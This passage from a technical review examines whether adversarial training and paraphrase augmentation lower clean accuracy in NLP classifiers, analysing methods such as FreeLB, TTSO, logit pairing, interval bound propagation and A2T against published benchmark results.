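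Adversarial training may also improve clean accuracy by limiting representation collapse, the damage that fine-tuning can do to the general-purpose representations a model has already learned. Chen, Lv and Su (2025), in *RanAT4BIE*, favour this explanation but acknowledge that the theory is incomplete. It would fit the SMART result on RTE, where limiting how fast the model's outputs could change worked almost as well as the full method.

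If regularization is the reason, the gain should shrink as training data grow. The GLUE tasks differ in too many other ways to test this. Jiang and colleagues tested it better by varying the amount of data within one task. They started from a version of BERT already trained on several related tasks. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, SMART added 0.6 points with 549 training pairs, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with all 549,367. On SciTail, which contains science questions, the gain stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 points throughout. The SNLI figures fit the prediction, but all these differences are small.

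### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

The main objection to this evidence is that the perturbations are not text. A model may gain clean accuracy from them and still fail when someone rewords the input. That gain would not show that the trade-off can be avoided, because the model would not have become robust to rewording.

Zhu and colleagues argue that their adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text because it can change word vectors in ways that no choice of words could. That claim also requires its small perturbations to cover every word swap, and they probably do not. In one check, Zhu and colleagues limited the perturbation to 1% of the overall size of the text's word vectors. In a 20-word sentence with vectors of equal length, that allows a single word's vector to move by at most 4.5% of its length. In Miyato and colleagues' network, which is a different model,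 even the nearest neighbour of "great" was more than half a vector length away, over ten times as far.

FreeLB made RoBERTa-large more robust to perturbations of its word embeddings. On CoLA, it reduced the median increase in loss from the worst perturbation found near each example by more than three quarters. This result leaves open whether FreeLB also makes the model more robust to changes of wording.

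*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) tested several defences against two attacks on real text: TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, and TextBugger. On SST-2, FreeLB raised BERT-base's clean accuracy from 91.54% to 91.98%, which means it classified eight more of the 1,821 test texts correctly. The model's accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 6.59% to 8.57%. Another method, TTSO, reached 41.63% under the same attack, with clean accuracy of 91.71%.

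The benchmark also covers a second set of film reviews, MRPC and SciTail, each with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a more recent model of the same kind). The changes from ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over these 12 combinations, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Training time on SST-2, compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (worst embedding perturbation only) | −0.2 points | +1.4 points | 6.3 times |
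| FreeLB | +0.4 | +1.8 | 2.6 times |
| TAVAT (another embedding method) | +0.4 | +3.4 | 4.2 times |
| Label smoothing | +0.1 | +6.3 | 1.1 times |
| TTSO | −0.2 | +31.3 | 1.1 times |

FreeLB raised clean accuracy in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 1.5 points with DeBERTa on MRPC. Its effect on accuracy under TextFooler ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 9.2. It helped somewhat more against TextBugger, by 3.1 points on average. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a confidence below 100% and involves no perturbation, protected better against TextFooler than any of the three embedding methods.

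An independent test also found the gain in clean accuracy, but with very little robustness to synonyms. This makes the gain a much weaker counterexample to the trade-off, because a model that still fails on about 90% of attacked SST-2 texts has barely reduced its reliance on whatever non-robust cues it uses.

SMART offers one piece of evidence in the other direction. ANLI is a set of inference problems that people wrote to mislead language models, so its hard examples are real text. Jiang and colleagues report 57.1% accuracy on its test set for RoBERTa-large trained with SMART, compared with the 53.7% another team got with ordinary training on the same data. However, ANLI does not test whether a model keeps its answer when a text is reworded.

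### How TTSO works, and why its lead may be misleading

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, devised the method that Wang and Lin call TTSO. A classifier computes a score $l_c$ for each class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. TTSO raises it during training, to 10 in the benchmark, which pulls the probabilities closer together. The model must then push the scores further apart to reach the same loss. With two classes, a probability of 90% requires the scores to differ by 2.2 when $T$ is 1 and by 22 when $T$ is 10. Raina and colleagues reason that an attacker must then shift the scores more to change the answer.

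But the temperature returns to 1 when the model is in use. A score difference of 22 then gives the other class a probability of about one in 3.5 billion. Attacks such as TextFooler choose words by how much each swap lowers the probability of the correct answer. When the model is this confident, most swaps barely change that probability, so the search can fail even though a successful set of swaps exists.

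Raina and colleagues showed this on Rotten Tomatoes with a normally trained DeBERTa. Raising the model's confidence after training, without changing any of its answers, lifted its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. They call this apparent gain an "illusion of robustness". When an attacker rescaled the scores to sensible probabilities, used them to search for damaging swaps, and applied those swaps to the original model, accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

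Their own tests of high-temperature training use this correction. At a temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. Adding the high temperature to FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 19.5% to 25.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 88.0%. TTSO therefore gives some real robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about a point.

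Wang and Lin ran the attacks with their default settings, which do not correct for overconfidence. On the same kind of film reviews, with a later version of DeBERTa, they found that accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%. The two set-ups differ in temperature and model, but the gain was 38 points without the correction and 8 points with it, which suggests that much of TTSO's lead comes from disrupting the attack's search.

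The gains under attack also varied widely across tasks, which is a reason for caution. TTSO gained 31 to 48 points under TextFooler on the film reviews and MRPC, but only about 8 on SciTail. On Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, it reached 59.2% under attack, compared with 59.0% for FreeLB and 58.0% for ordinary training.

Wang and Lin also propose TTSO++, which adjusts the temperature according to the model's uncertainty about each text. It did slightly better than TTSO on average, but the adjustment is small. With two classes, their formula raises the temperature from 10 to at most 10.35.

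### Recent uses

Researchers continue to use embedding perturbations for clean accuracy alone, while related work on large language models perturbs their internal layers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, to find names of chemicals, genes and diseases and to identify relations between substances. These are its F1 scores on five datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART penalty |
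|---|---|---|---|
| BC5-chem | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| BC5-disease | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| BC2GM | 84.5 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| NCBI-disease | 87.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| DDI | 82.4 | 83.0 | 82.5 |

On a sixth dataset, ChemProt, they give two different scores for FreeLB, 81.1 and 79.3, both above the ordinary model's 77.2. They did not report the variation between runs or test the models under attack. Applying the perturbations to a random half of the batches worked about as well as applying them to all, so a modest amount of adversarial training seems to be enough.

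In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an argument is logically valid when some of its premises are irrelevant. A system that combined FreeLB with three other additions to the loss reached 99.47% accuracy, compared with 98.95% for the baseline. The reported scores fit a test of 190 arguments, so the difference is one argument. Without FreeLB, the combination judged three fewer arguments correctly, scoring 97.89%. A consistency penalty between simple and complex wordings of the same argument also reached 99.47% with less computation, and Shaikh and colleagues chose it over FreeLB for their final system.

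## How much clean accuracy does training on paraphrases cost?

Paraphrases, unlike embedding perturbations, are real text, so training on them should help directly with reworded input. It usually lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, and often by too little to measure, but the drop can be much larger on small datasets or when the model learns from the paraphrases through a consistency penalty. In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) compared that penalty with plain augmentation on the same task.

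### The task and the paraphrases

A voice assistant must identify what a command asks for (the intent) and the details (the slots). "What's the weather in Sydney today" has the intent "find the weather", the location slot "Sydney" and the time slot "today". Einolghozati and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the intent and every slot were right. Most mistakes on such data are in the slots. Schuster, Shah and colleagues, who collected the commands, trained an English model that got 99.1% of intents right but only 90.9% of whole commands (*Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog*, 2018).

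Schuster and colleagues asked native speakers to write commands for each intent. Two annotators labelled each command, and a third settled disagreements. Einolghozati and colleagues used the commands from this set about alarms and the weather, with about 25,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 7,000 for testing. Their baseline, a recurrent network, got 87.1% of the test commands right.

They translated each training command into Spanish or Czech and back, and kept the five most likely results, leaving out any already in the training set. Each variant was given the same intent label as its original. Translation can change or drop the words that fill the slots, so the baseline model labelled the slots in the variants. Nobody corrected these labels, and some variants made no sense. The loss on the variants had a tenth of the weight of the loss on the originals, although equal weights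 lowered clean accuracy on the development set by less than a point.

### The adversarial test sets

Einolghozati and colleagues built four adversarial sets by rewording the test commands. Three used back-translation, one through Spanish and two through Czech with different translation systems. For the fourth, they trained a network to reproduce commands and added noise to its internal representation so that its output differed slightly from the original.

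They kept only the variants for which the baseline predicted a different intent than for the original. Two people then labelled each variant by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and they removed meaningless or ambiguous commands.

The baseline scored 29.2% on average on the remaining variants. If they had all kept their original intents, it would have scored close to zero, because it rarely misclassified the originals. Its new answer was therefore correct in more than a quarter of the cases, mostly because the rewording had changed what the command asked for. The share of variants with changed intents must be much lower among all variants, since the selection favours such cases. But the training variants came from the same kind of back-translation and kept their original labels, so some of those labels must have been wrong.

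### Logit pairing

The consistency penalty in this study comes from image research. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, observed that adversarial training teaches a model to put an attacked picture in the right class, but not that the picture is a version of one particular original. They added a penalty on the difference between the two pictures' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities:

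$$L(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|f_\theta(x_i) - f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the loss for adversarial training on a batch of $m$ pictures, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked version of picture $x_i$, and $f_\theta$ gives the logits. On SVHN, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 44.4% to 46.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.9% to 96.2%. On MNIST, it raised both accuracies. The method's best-known result, 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, did not hold for the model that Kannan and colleagues released. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced that model's accuracy to 0.6% with a longer attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), though Kannan and colleagues told them that the original figures came from other models.

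Einolghozati and colleagues replaced the attacked picture with a back-translated command. Their penalty compares the original and back-translated commands' logits for the intent and any shared slot labels, and it also compares paraphrases of the same command with each other. They kept the name "adversarial logit pairing", but their version doesn't search for the most damaging variant. Both methods use the same paraphrases, augmentation as labeled training examples and logit pairing for these comparisons.

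### What each method cost

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.1% | 29.2% |
| Five baseline models combined | 88.2% | 31.2% |
| Augmentation, Spanish | 86.8% | 39.1% |
| Augmentation, Czech | 86.8% | 39.0% |
| Augmentation, both languages | 86.4% | 40.3% |
| Logit pairing, Spanish | 84.7% | 37.2% |
| Logit pairing and augmentation, Spanish | 83.8% | 38.3% |
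| Logit pairing (Spanish and Czech data) and augmentation, both languages | 83.6% | 41.3% |

With 7,000 test commands, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of 0.4 points. The margin of error for the difference between two models is 1.1 points if their errors are independent, and 0.8 points if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Augmentation with both languages lost 0.7 points, or about 50 commands, which may be due to chance. Logit pairing with Spanish lost 2.4 points, or about 170 commands, which is too many for sampling error to explain.

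These margins do not include variation between training runs, which Einolghozati and colleagues did not report. But adding logit pairing to augmentation also lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points with Spanish and by 2.8 with both languages, and three losses of similar size are unlikely to all be due to chance.

The extra loss came with little or no gain in robustness. With Spanish paraphrases, augmentation alone beat logit pairing alone on both measures. With both languages, adding logit pairing to augmentation raised adversarial accuracy by one point. Einolghozati and colleagues do not give the sizes of the adversarial sets, so it is unclear whether that gain is due to chance.

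The 11-point gain from augmentation needs a correction, because the adversarial sets contain only commands on which the baseline changed its answer. Any other model would tend to score higher on them, even one trained the same way, because some of its mistakes would fall on other commands. The combination of five baseline models, which gives a rough idea of this effect, scored only two points above the single baseline, so most of the 11 points came from the paraphrases.

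Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often users phrase commands in such awkward ways. Suppose that a share $s$ of real commands resembles the adversarial sets and the rest resembles the clean test set. Augmentation with both languages then improves overall accuracy if

$$11.1\,s > 0.7\,(1-s)$$

which requires $s$ to be above about 6%. With logit pairing added, the threshold is about 22%. Einolghozati and colleagues expected true adversarial examples to be sparse even among their paraphrases, which is a reason to prefer augmentation alone.

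### Why the penalty may have cost more

Einolghozati and colleagues hypothesize that logit pairing stops the model from using the kind of weakly correlated features that Tsipras and colleagues describe, while augmentation leaves them available. They did not measure which features either model used.

One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. They also tried "clean logit pairing", which penalises differences between the model's logits for unaltered commands that have the same intent and slots. Clean accuracy fell to 84.9%, and they again suggested that the model had lost its weak features. But adversarial accuracy also fell, from 29.2% to 25.3%, when it should have risen if the lost features were the ones that fail when a command is reworded. Part of the loss may come from the training settings, because they trained this model at a tenth of the usual learning rate and for five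 more passes through the data, and they do not say whether they trained the other logit-pairing models the same way.

Another possible explanation is that a model can lower the penalty by becoming less confident, because a squared difference between logits shrinks if all the logits shrink. Kannan and colleagues noticed something similar on handwritten digits, where penalising large logits and adding noise to the training images gave 86.4% accuracy under attack without pairing any images.

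Faulty variants could also contribute, because the penalty pushes the two sets of scores together even when translation has changed a command's intent. In augmentation, the same variants carry wrong labels but count for only a tenth as much as the originals. Einolghozati and colleagues give results for only one penalty weight, 0.01, so it is unclear whether a lighter penalty would keep the robustness while losing less clean accuracy.

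### Clean accuracy in other studies of paraphrase training

A larger study of dialogue systems also found that augmentation barely reduced clean accuracy. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) trained five kinds of model on data with a mixture of four changes: paraphrases, small edits to words, simulated speech-recognition errors, and hesitations such as "um". They averaged every result over five runs. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about travel and restaurants with 8,438 training dialogues, clean F1 changed by less than 0.1 points for four of the models and fell by 0.5 for the other. BERT's F1 fell from 93.4 to 93.3 on unaltered text, while its average over the four kinds of altered text rose from 87.0 to 91.1.

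On Frames, whose training set has only 1,095 dialogues, the two models without pretraining gained about 1.5 points of clean F1, and extra text helps most when training data is scarce. The labels in this study were also unusually good. The paraphrasing model worked from the labels, a filter removed paraphrases with missing or added information, and annotators judged that 97–98% of a sample of 1,000 paraphrases kept their meaning and labels.

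The kind of paraphrase may also matter. Iyyer and colleagues compared their network, which changes a sentence's grammatical structure, with back-translation through Czech. They used SST, the sentiment dataset that SST-2 comes from, and SICK, a set of short sentence pairs for natural language inference. They called an example "broken" if the model got the original right but at least one paraphrase wrong.

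| Task and added paraphrases | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Broken before | Broken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, syntactic | 83.1% | 83.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| SST, back-translated | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| SICK, syntactic | 82.1% | 82.7% | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| SICK, back-translated | 82.1% | 82.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |

Back-translation on SST is the only case with a visible loss, and it brought no robustness. The loss may be due to chance, since it amounts to about 15 of the 1,821 test sentences, or 0.8 points, and the margin for a difference on a test of that size is about 2.4 points. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this result to the lack of syntactic variety in back-translated text. Label errors may also have contributed, since in a crowdsourced check only 68% of the adversarial examples from this combination kept their label, compared with 77–81% for the other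 three.

### Paraphrases when labelled data are scarce

In *RIFF*, Najafi and Fyshe (2024) first trained a paraphrasing model to prefer rewordings that the classifier labels correctly. This is the reverse of adversarial training, and it should produce fewer faulty labels. They then trained RoBERTa-large on only 16 labelled examples per class, with eight paraphrases of each. In a related test with 128 examples per class, training the paraphrasing model this way made its paraphrases more faithful to the originals but less varied.

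They tried seven ways of adapting the model to six classification tasks. The table gives clean accuracy averaged over all six, and separately for TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they require.

| What the training adjusts | Average, no paraphrases | Average, paraphrases | TREC, no paraphrases | TREC, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 83.0% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 84.2% |
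| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 82.6% | 82.3% | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| Word vectors | 78.9% | 80.2% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| Added prompt vectors | 76.1% | 78.3% | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Output layer | 76.0% | 77.8% | 62.4% | 70.7% |
| Wording of the prompt | 75.0% | 75.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| A separate classifier | 70.9% | 71.9% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

The weaker methods gained up to 2.2 points on average, while the two strongest gained nothing. On TREC, LoRA lost 4.5 points, about three times the standard error calculated from the spread over five training sets. But this is the largest loss among 42 comparisons, and chance alone could produce one that large. If the loss is real, it is probably because small changes in a question's wording can change the type of answer it seems to call for.

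Najafi and Fyshe also used paraphrases at test time, averaging the model's predictions over a text and eight paraphrases of it. This raised every method's average accuracy above its level without paraphrases. LoRA's, for example, rose from 82.6% to 82.9%. Averaging requires nine predictions for each text instead of one.

### A detector of AI-written text

The largest losses come from detecting AI involvement in a text, a task where the wording itself is the evidence. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, trained a detector to sort texts into four classes: written by a person, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI, and written entirely by AI. They added paraphrases of the AI-involved texts to the training data and kept the original labels. The paraphrases came from DIPPER, a model that can disguise AI-written text.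 They also tested the detector on paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which were not used in training.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after training on one round of paraphrases. The DIPPER test sets mix unaltered texts with paraphrased ones.

| Type of text and AI model that edited or wrote it | Clean | DIPPER | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-4o | 98.1% → 98.6% | 77.0% → 94.8% | 62.1% → 86.9% |
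| News, Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% → 96.9% | 67.9% → 94.9% | 49.0% → 81.3% |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 96.7% → 94.2% | 87.1% → 93.3% | 63.2% → 65.2% |
| Stories, Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7% → 98.9% | 88.7% → 96.7% | 74.4% → 81.9% |
| Research papers, GPT-4o | 72.9% → 60.8% | 56.7% → 61.6% | 75.4% → 63.3% |
| Research papers, Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% → 85.9% | 59.3% → 84.8% | 50.3% → 72.9% |

The clean accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 359 texts for news and stories and 199 for research papers. For tests of that size, the changes on news and stories are within the margin of error, but the losses of 12.1 and 7.0 points on research papers exceed it. The research paper dataset is the smallest, with 204 human originals compared with about 600 in each of the others, so if limited data causes the loss, it should be largest there.

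Adding texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice lowered clean accuracy by a further 0.8 to 2.2 points on news and stories, but raised it from 60.8% back to 71.9% on the papers edited by GPT-4o. That 11-point change came from adding more of the same kind of data, which suggests that training on so few papers is unstable.

The labels are also questionable. A lightly edited paper kept its "lightly edited" label even after DIPPER, an AI model that rewrites text heavily, had reworded it. Zhao and colleagues defend this by saying that the label describes how the text was first written. But a detector has only the text, so it must put heavily reworded papers in the same class as barely altered ones. On the papers edited by GPT-4o, the F1 score fell from 60 to 32 for light editing and from 82 to 61 for human writing, while it rose slightly for fully AI-written text.

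### Do the gains transfer to other paraphrasers?

Robustness to one paraphraser is of limited use, because users do not reword their requests with the translation system that produced the training data. The adversarial sets of Einolghozati and colleagues allow a direct check of whether it carries over to others. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, on each set.

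| Training | Spanish, same system | Czech, same system | Czech, other system | Noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five baseline models combined | +2.3 | −0.2 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| Augmentation, Spanish | +20.1 | +7.2 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| Augmentation, Czech | +10.6 | +16.5 | +8.6 | +3.7 |
| Augmentation, both languages | +19.4 | +13.2 | +8.7 | +3.2 |
| Logit pairing, Spanish | +23.9 | +1.3 | +8.0 | −1.1 |
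| Logit pairing and augmentation, both languages | +21.1 | +14.3 | +13.0 | −0.2 |

Gains were largest when the test used the same language and translation system as the training. Changing only the translation system reduced the gain from Czech augmentation from 16.5 points to 8.6. On commands from the noisy network, augmentation did at most two points better than combining five baseline models. The two logit-pairing models in the table did slightly worse than the baseline, and adding a second language did not help on these commands either.

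Training the detector of AI-written text on DIPPER's paraphrases had mixed effects on its accuracy on GPT-5.1's paraphrases. On news, accuracy rose by 25 to 32 points. On stories edited by GPT-4o, it rose by only two points, compared with six on the DIPPER test. On papers edited by GPT-4o, it fell by 12 points, as much as clean accuracy did. Before the extra training, the detector had found those paraphrases no harder than the unaltered papers, so there was no gap in accuracy for the training to close.

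Neither Iyyer and colleagues nor Najafi and Fyshe tested whether robustness transfers to paraphrases from a different source. Iyyer and colleagues used the same grammatical templates for training and testing, and they caution that their result shows robustness only to those templates. Najafi and Fyshe found that training on paraphrases made their models more robust, but they tested on paraphrases from the same model that had supplied the training data.

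Liu and colleagues tested whether training on some kinds of change helps with others by leaving one kind out of the training mixture at a time. Without paraphrases in the mixture, BERT scored 88.6 on paraphrased text, compared with 88.5 with no augmentation, so training on the other three kinds barely helped. Even with paraphrases included, the score rose only to 89.5, whereas training on simulated speech errors raised the score on such errors by more than seven points.

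Liu and colleagues also recorded 240 spoken requests from real people, who chose their own words. Augmentation raised BERT's F1 on these requests from 65.2 to 69.1. When they sorted the mistakes by cause, they found that those due to the characteristics of speech fell from 14 to 11 and those due to noise from 12 to 10. Mistakes due to varied wording, the largest group, fell only from 21 to 20.

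## Does the cost grow with the strength of the training adversary?

Training on a few paraphrases of each text usually lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Jia and colleagues set a much stricter requirement, training classifiers to be right on every combination of allowed synonyms. Clean accuracy fell by eight points on film reviews and by four on the natural language inference dataset SNLI.

### Training for a guarantee

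Their method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. It starts from the box around the vectors of each word's allowed substitutes, which gives every coordinate a lowest value $\ell$ and a highest value $u$. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $a^\top z + b$, and that sum must lie in the range

$$a^\top\,\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a|^\top\,\frac{u-\ell}{2}$$

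where $|a|$ stands for the weights without their signs. Similar rules cover the network's other operations. For a multiplication, the method tries the four combinations of lowest and highest inputs and keeps the smallest and largest products. The final range is that of the loss, and training lowers its upper end.

Each range contains every value that the allowed substitutions can produce, but it can be much too wide. Suppose a word has one substitute, and the two words have the vectors $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. A unit that adds the two coordinates outputs 1 for either word. The method uses only each coordinate's range, 0 to 1, so it computes a range from 0 to 2 for the sum, as if there were also words at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Later layers add to the error, because the ranges don't capture which units rise and fall together. Jia and colleagues suggest that the excess builds up most in recurrent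 networks, where the chain of computations is long. Their recurrent network reached 64.7% accuracy under attack on film reviews, compared with 75.0% for a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text.

Loose bounds over-constrain the model because training penalises it for mistakes on combinations of values that no text could produce. The model can reduce this penalty by moving the vectors of substitutes closer together or by reacting less to words in general, but both can discard information that helps on unaltered text. Jia and colleagues eased the problem by having the network transform the word vectors before they drew the boxes, which made the boxes fit the substitutes more tightly. Without this step, they could guarantee correct answers on at most 52.2% of reviews, about the same score as a model that always gives the same answer.

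The table compares this training with ordinary training and with augmentation that adds four random variants per text. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the most damaging versions of a text. The last column gives the share of texts for which the bounds prove that no allowed combination can make the answer wrong.

| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
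|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews, augmentation | not reported | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Film reviews, trained on bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, augmentation | not reported | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, trained on bounds | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, so the bounds are tight for the models trained on those bounds. On SNLI, training on bounds beat augmentation by only 6.5 points under attack. The attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair, which is far shorter than a film review, so a few random variants cover much more of the attacker's possible changes.

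The network trained on bounds classified only 86% of its clean training reviews correctly, a lower share than the ordinary network achieved on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not help. In Yang and colleagues' image experiments, adversarially trained networks instead fitted nearly all their training pictures but did much worse on new ones. Extra data can narrow that kind of gap, but it is unlikely to help a network that cannot fit the data it already has. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help. If so, part of the eight-point loss comes from how they obtained the guarantee rather than from robustness itself.

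Some of the accuracy may also have been lost in gaining robustness that the test did not measure. During training the adversary could use all of a word's listed neighbours, but in the test a language model first removed the implausible ones. The lists are also imperfect. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours, one group held 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their training allows only one step along a chain, so it does not force the model to treat all these words alike. But wherever a favourable and an unfavourable word share a neighbour, the training requirements conflict.

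### Training on word swaps found by search

Training on whatever damaging swaps a quick search can find takes less computation, but comes without any guarantee. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces one such method, A2T. It uses the gradient of the loss to rank the words in a text by importance, then replaces them in that order until the model's answer changes. Each replacement must be the same part of speech, the new text must stay similar to the original, and at most 10% of the words may change. A2T generates new altered texts before each pass through the training data and weights the original and altered texts equally in the loss.

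Yoo and Qi compared two sources of substitutes. The first was a set of word vectors designed to keep antonyms apart, like the one Jia and colleagues used. The second was a masked language model, which hides a word and predicts what could stand in its place. Such a model chooses words that fit the context, and in "the acting was good", the word "bad" fits as well as "great". The table gives clean accuracy, in per cent, from experiments that they ran three times each:

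| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, word vectors | BERT, masked model | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, word vectors | RoBERTa, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.0 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4 | 85.6 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 96.3 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| SNLI | 90.3 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

Substitutes from the word vectors raised clean accuracy in six of the eight cases, but by at most half a point. Substitutes from the masked model lowered it in all eight, and the losses of 2.4 and 3.0 points on SNLI are well beyond sampling error. Yoo and Qi attribute the losses to substitutes that change the meaning, which would leave some variants with the wrong label. However, the masked-model version also dropped the requirement that a substitute's vector be close to the original's, so its adversary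 was less constrained. Against ordinarily trained BERT on IMDb, it succeeded 76.6% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the word-vector version. The greater loss of accuracy could therefore come from worse labels, a stronger attack or both.

The word-vector version is a mild adversary, which may be why training on it reduced clean accuracy so little. This training cut the attack's success rate against BERT on IMDb from 42.9% to 12.7%. But TextFooler, which may change more of the text, still succeeded 66.0% of the time, down from 85.0%. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

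Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that A2T lowered clean accuracy. They compared seven ways of training BERT on two sets of film reviews and measured robustness by the average success rate of four word-swap attacks (lower is better).

| Training | Clean accuracy, IMDb | Clean accuracy, Rotten Tomatoes | Attack success, IMDb | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes |
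|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 85.3% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Augmentation, masked words refilled | 93.5% | 85.2% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| Augmentation, back-translation | 93.4% | 85.0% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| A2T, word vectors | 92.6% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| A2T, masked model | 92.7% | 83.9% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| BERT-Attack (another word-swap attack) | 92.6% | 84.6% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| Embedding perturbation, consistency penalty | 93.2% | 86.5% | 71.4% | 61.5% |
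| Embedding perturbation, correct label | 93.8% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 60.5% |

Altinisik and colleagues found that A2T with word vectors lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy on IMDb, where Yoo and Qi had measured a gain of 0.5. The IMDb test set is too large for sampling error to explain the difference. Altinisik and colleagues used the settings that Yoo and Qi had proposed, but they do not report repeated runs, so variation between training runs could explain it. They also found that the two sources of substitutes reduced accuracy by about the same amount, which weakens the case that masked-model substitutes are more harmful.

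In the table, gains in robustness do not come with a fixed loss of clean accuracy. Back-translation gave the lowest attack success on IMDb and kept clean accuracy within 0.1 points of ordinary training. It took less than three times as long as ordinary training, while A2T took about twenty times as long. Altinisik and colleagues argue that translation seldom changes a sentence's label because it takes the whole sentence into account, while a search that swaps single words often does. Embedding perturbations gave the best clean accuracy but made the model slightly easier to attack on IMDb.

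Shi and Huang (2019) trained on changes that alter a text's meaning but not its label in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. If they do, replacing a shared word with the same new word in both sentences should not change the answer. For instance, two questions about the "purpose of life" can both become questions about the "measure of value". For sentences with different meanings, the attack adds shared words that might mislead the model.

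Although altered pairs made up only about 10% of each training batch, they raised BERT's accuracy under this attack from 24.1% to 66.0% on the QQP question pairs. Clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.1%, a drop slightly larger than the margin of error. On MRPC, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 87.0% and clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.9%, within the wider margin of error for that smaller test. The clean accuracy of two older networks changed by between −1.8 and +0.8 points.

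BERT's overall accuracy changed only modestly, but the kind of mistake it made shifted more. On MRPC, its accuracy on pairs with different meanings fell from 66.4% to 55.2%, while its accuracy on true paraphrases rose from 93.2% to 95.3%. The training had made it more likely to call two sentences paraphrases. Some of the altered pairs probably had wrong labels. When Shi and Huang asked crowd workers to label altered pairs that had fooled BERT, the majority agreed with the given label for 79% of the QQP pairs and 88% of the MRPC pairs, compared with 92% and 95% for unaltered pairs.

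### Training on heavily corrupted text

The strength of random corruption is easier to control than that of an attack, because the researcher can set the exact share of an input to damage. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small 10-layer network to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then fine-tuned copies of it on sequences in which zeros replaced a fixed share of the numbers, and used the original numbers as the correct answers.

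| Share of numbers replaced in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 60.0% |

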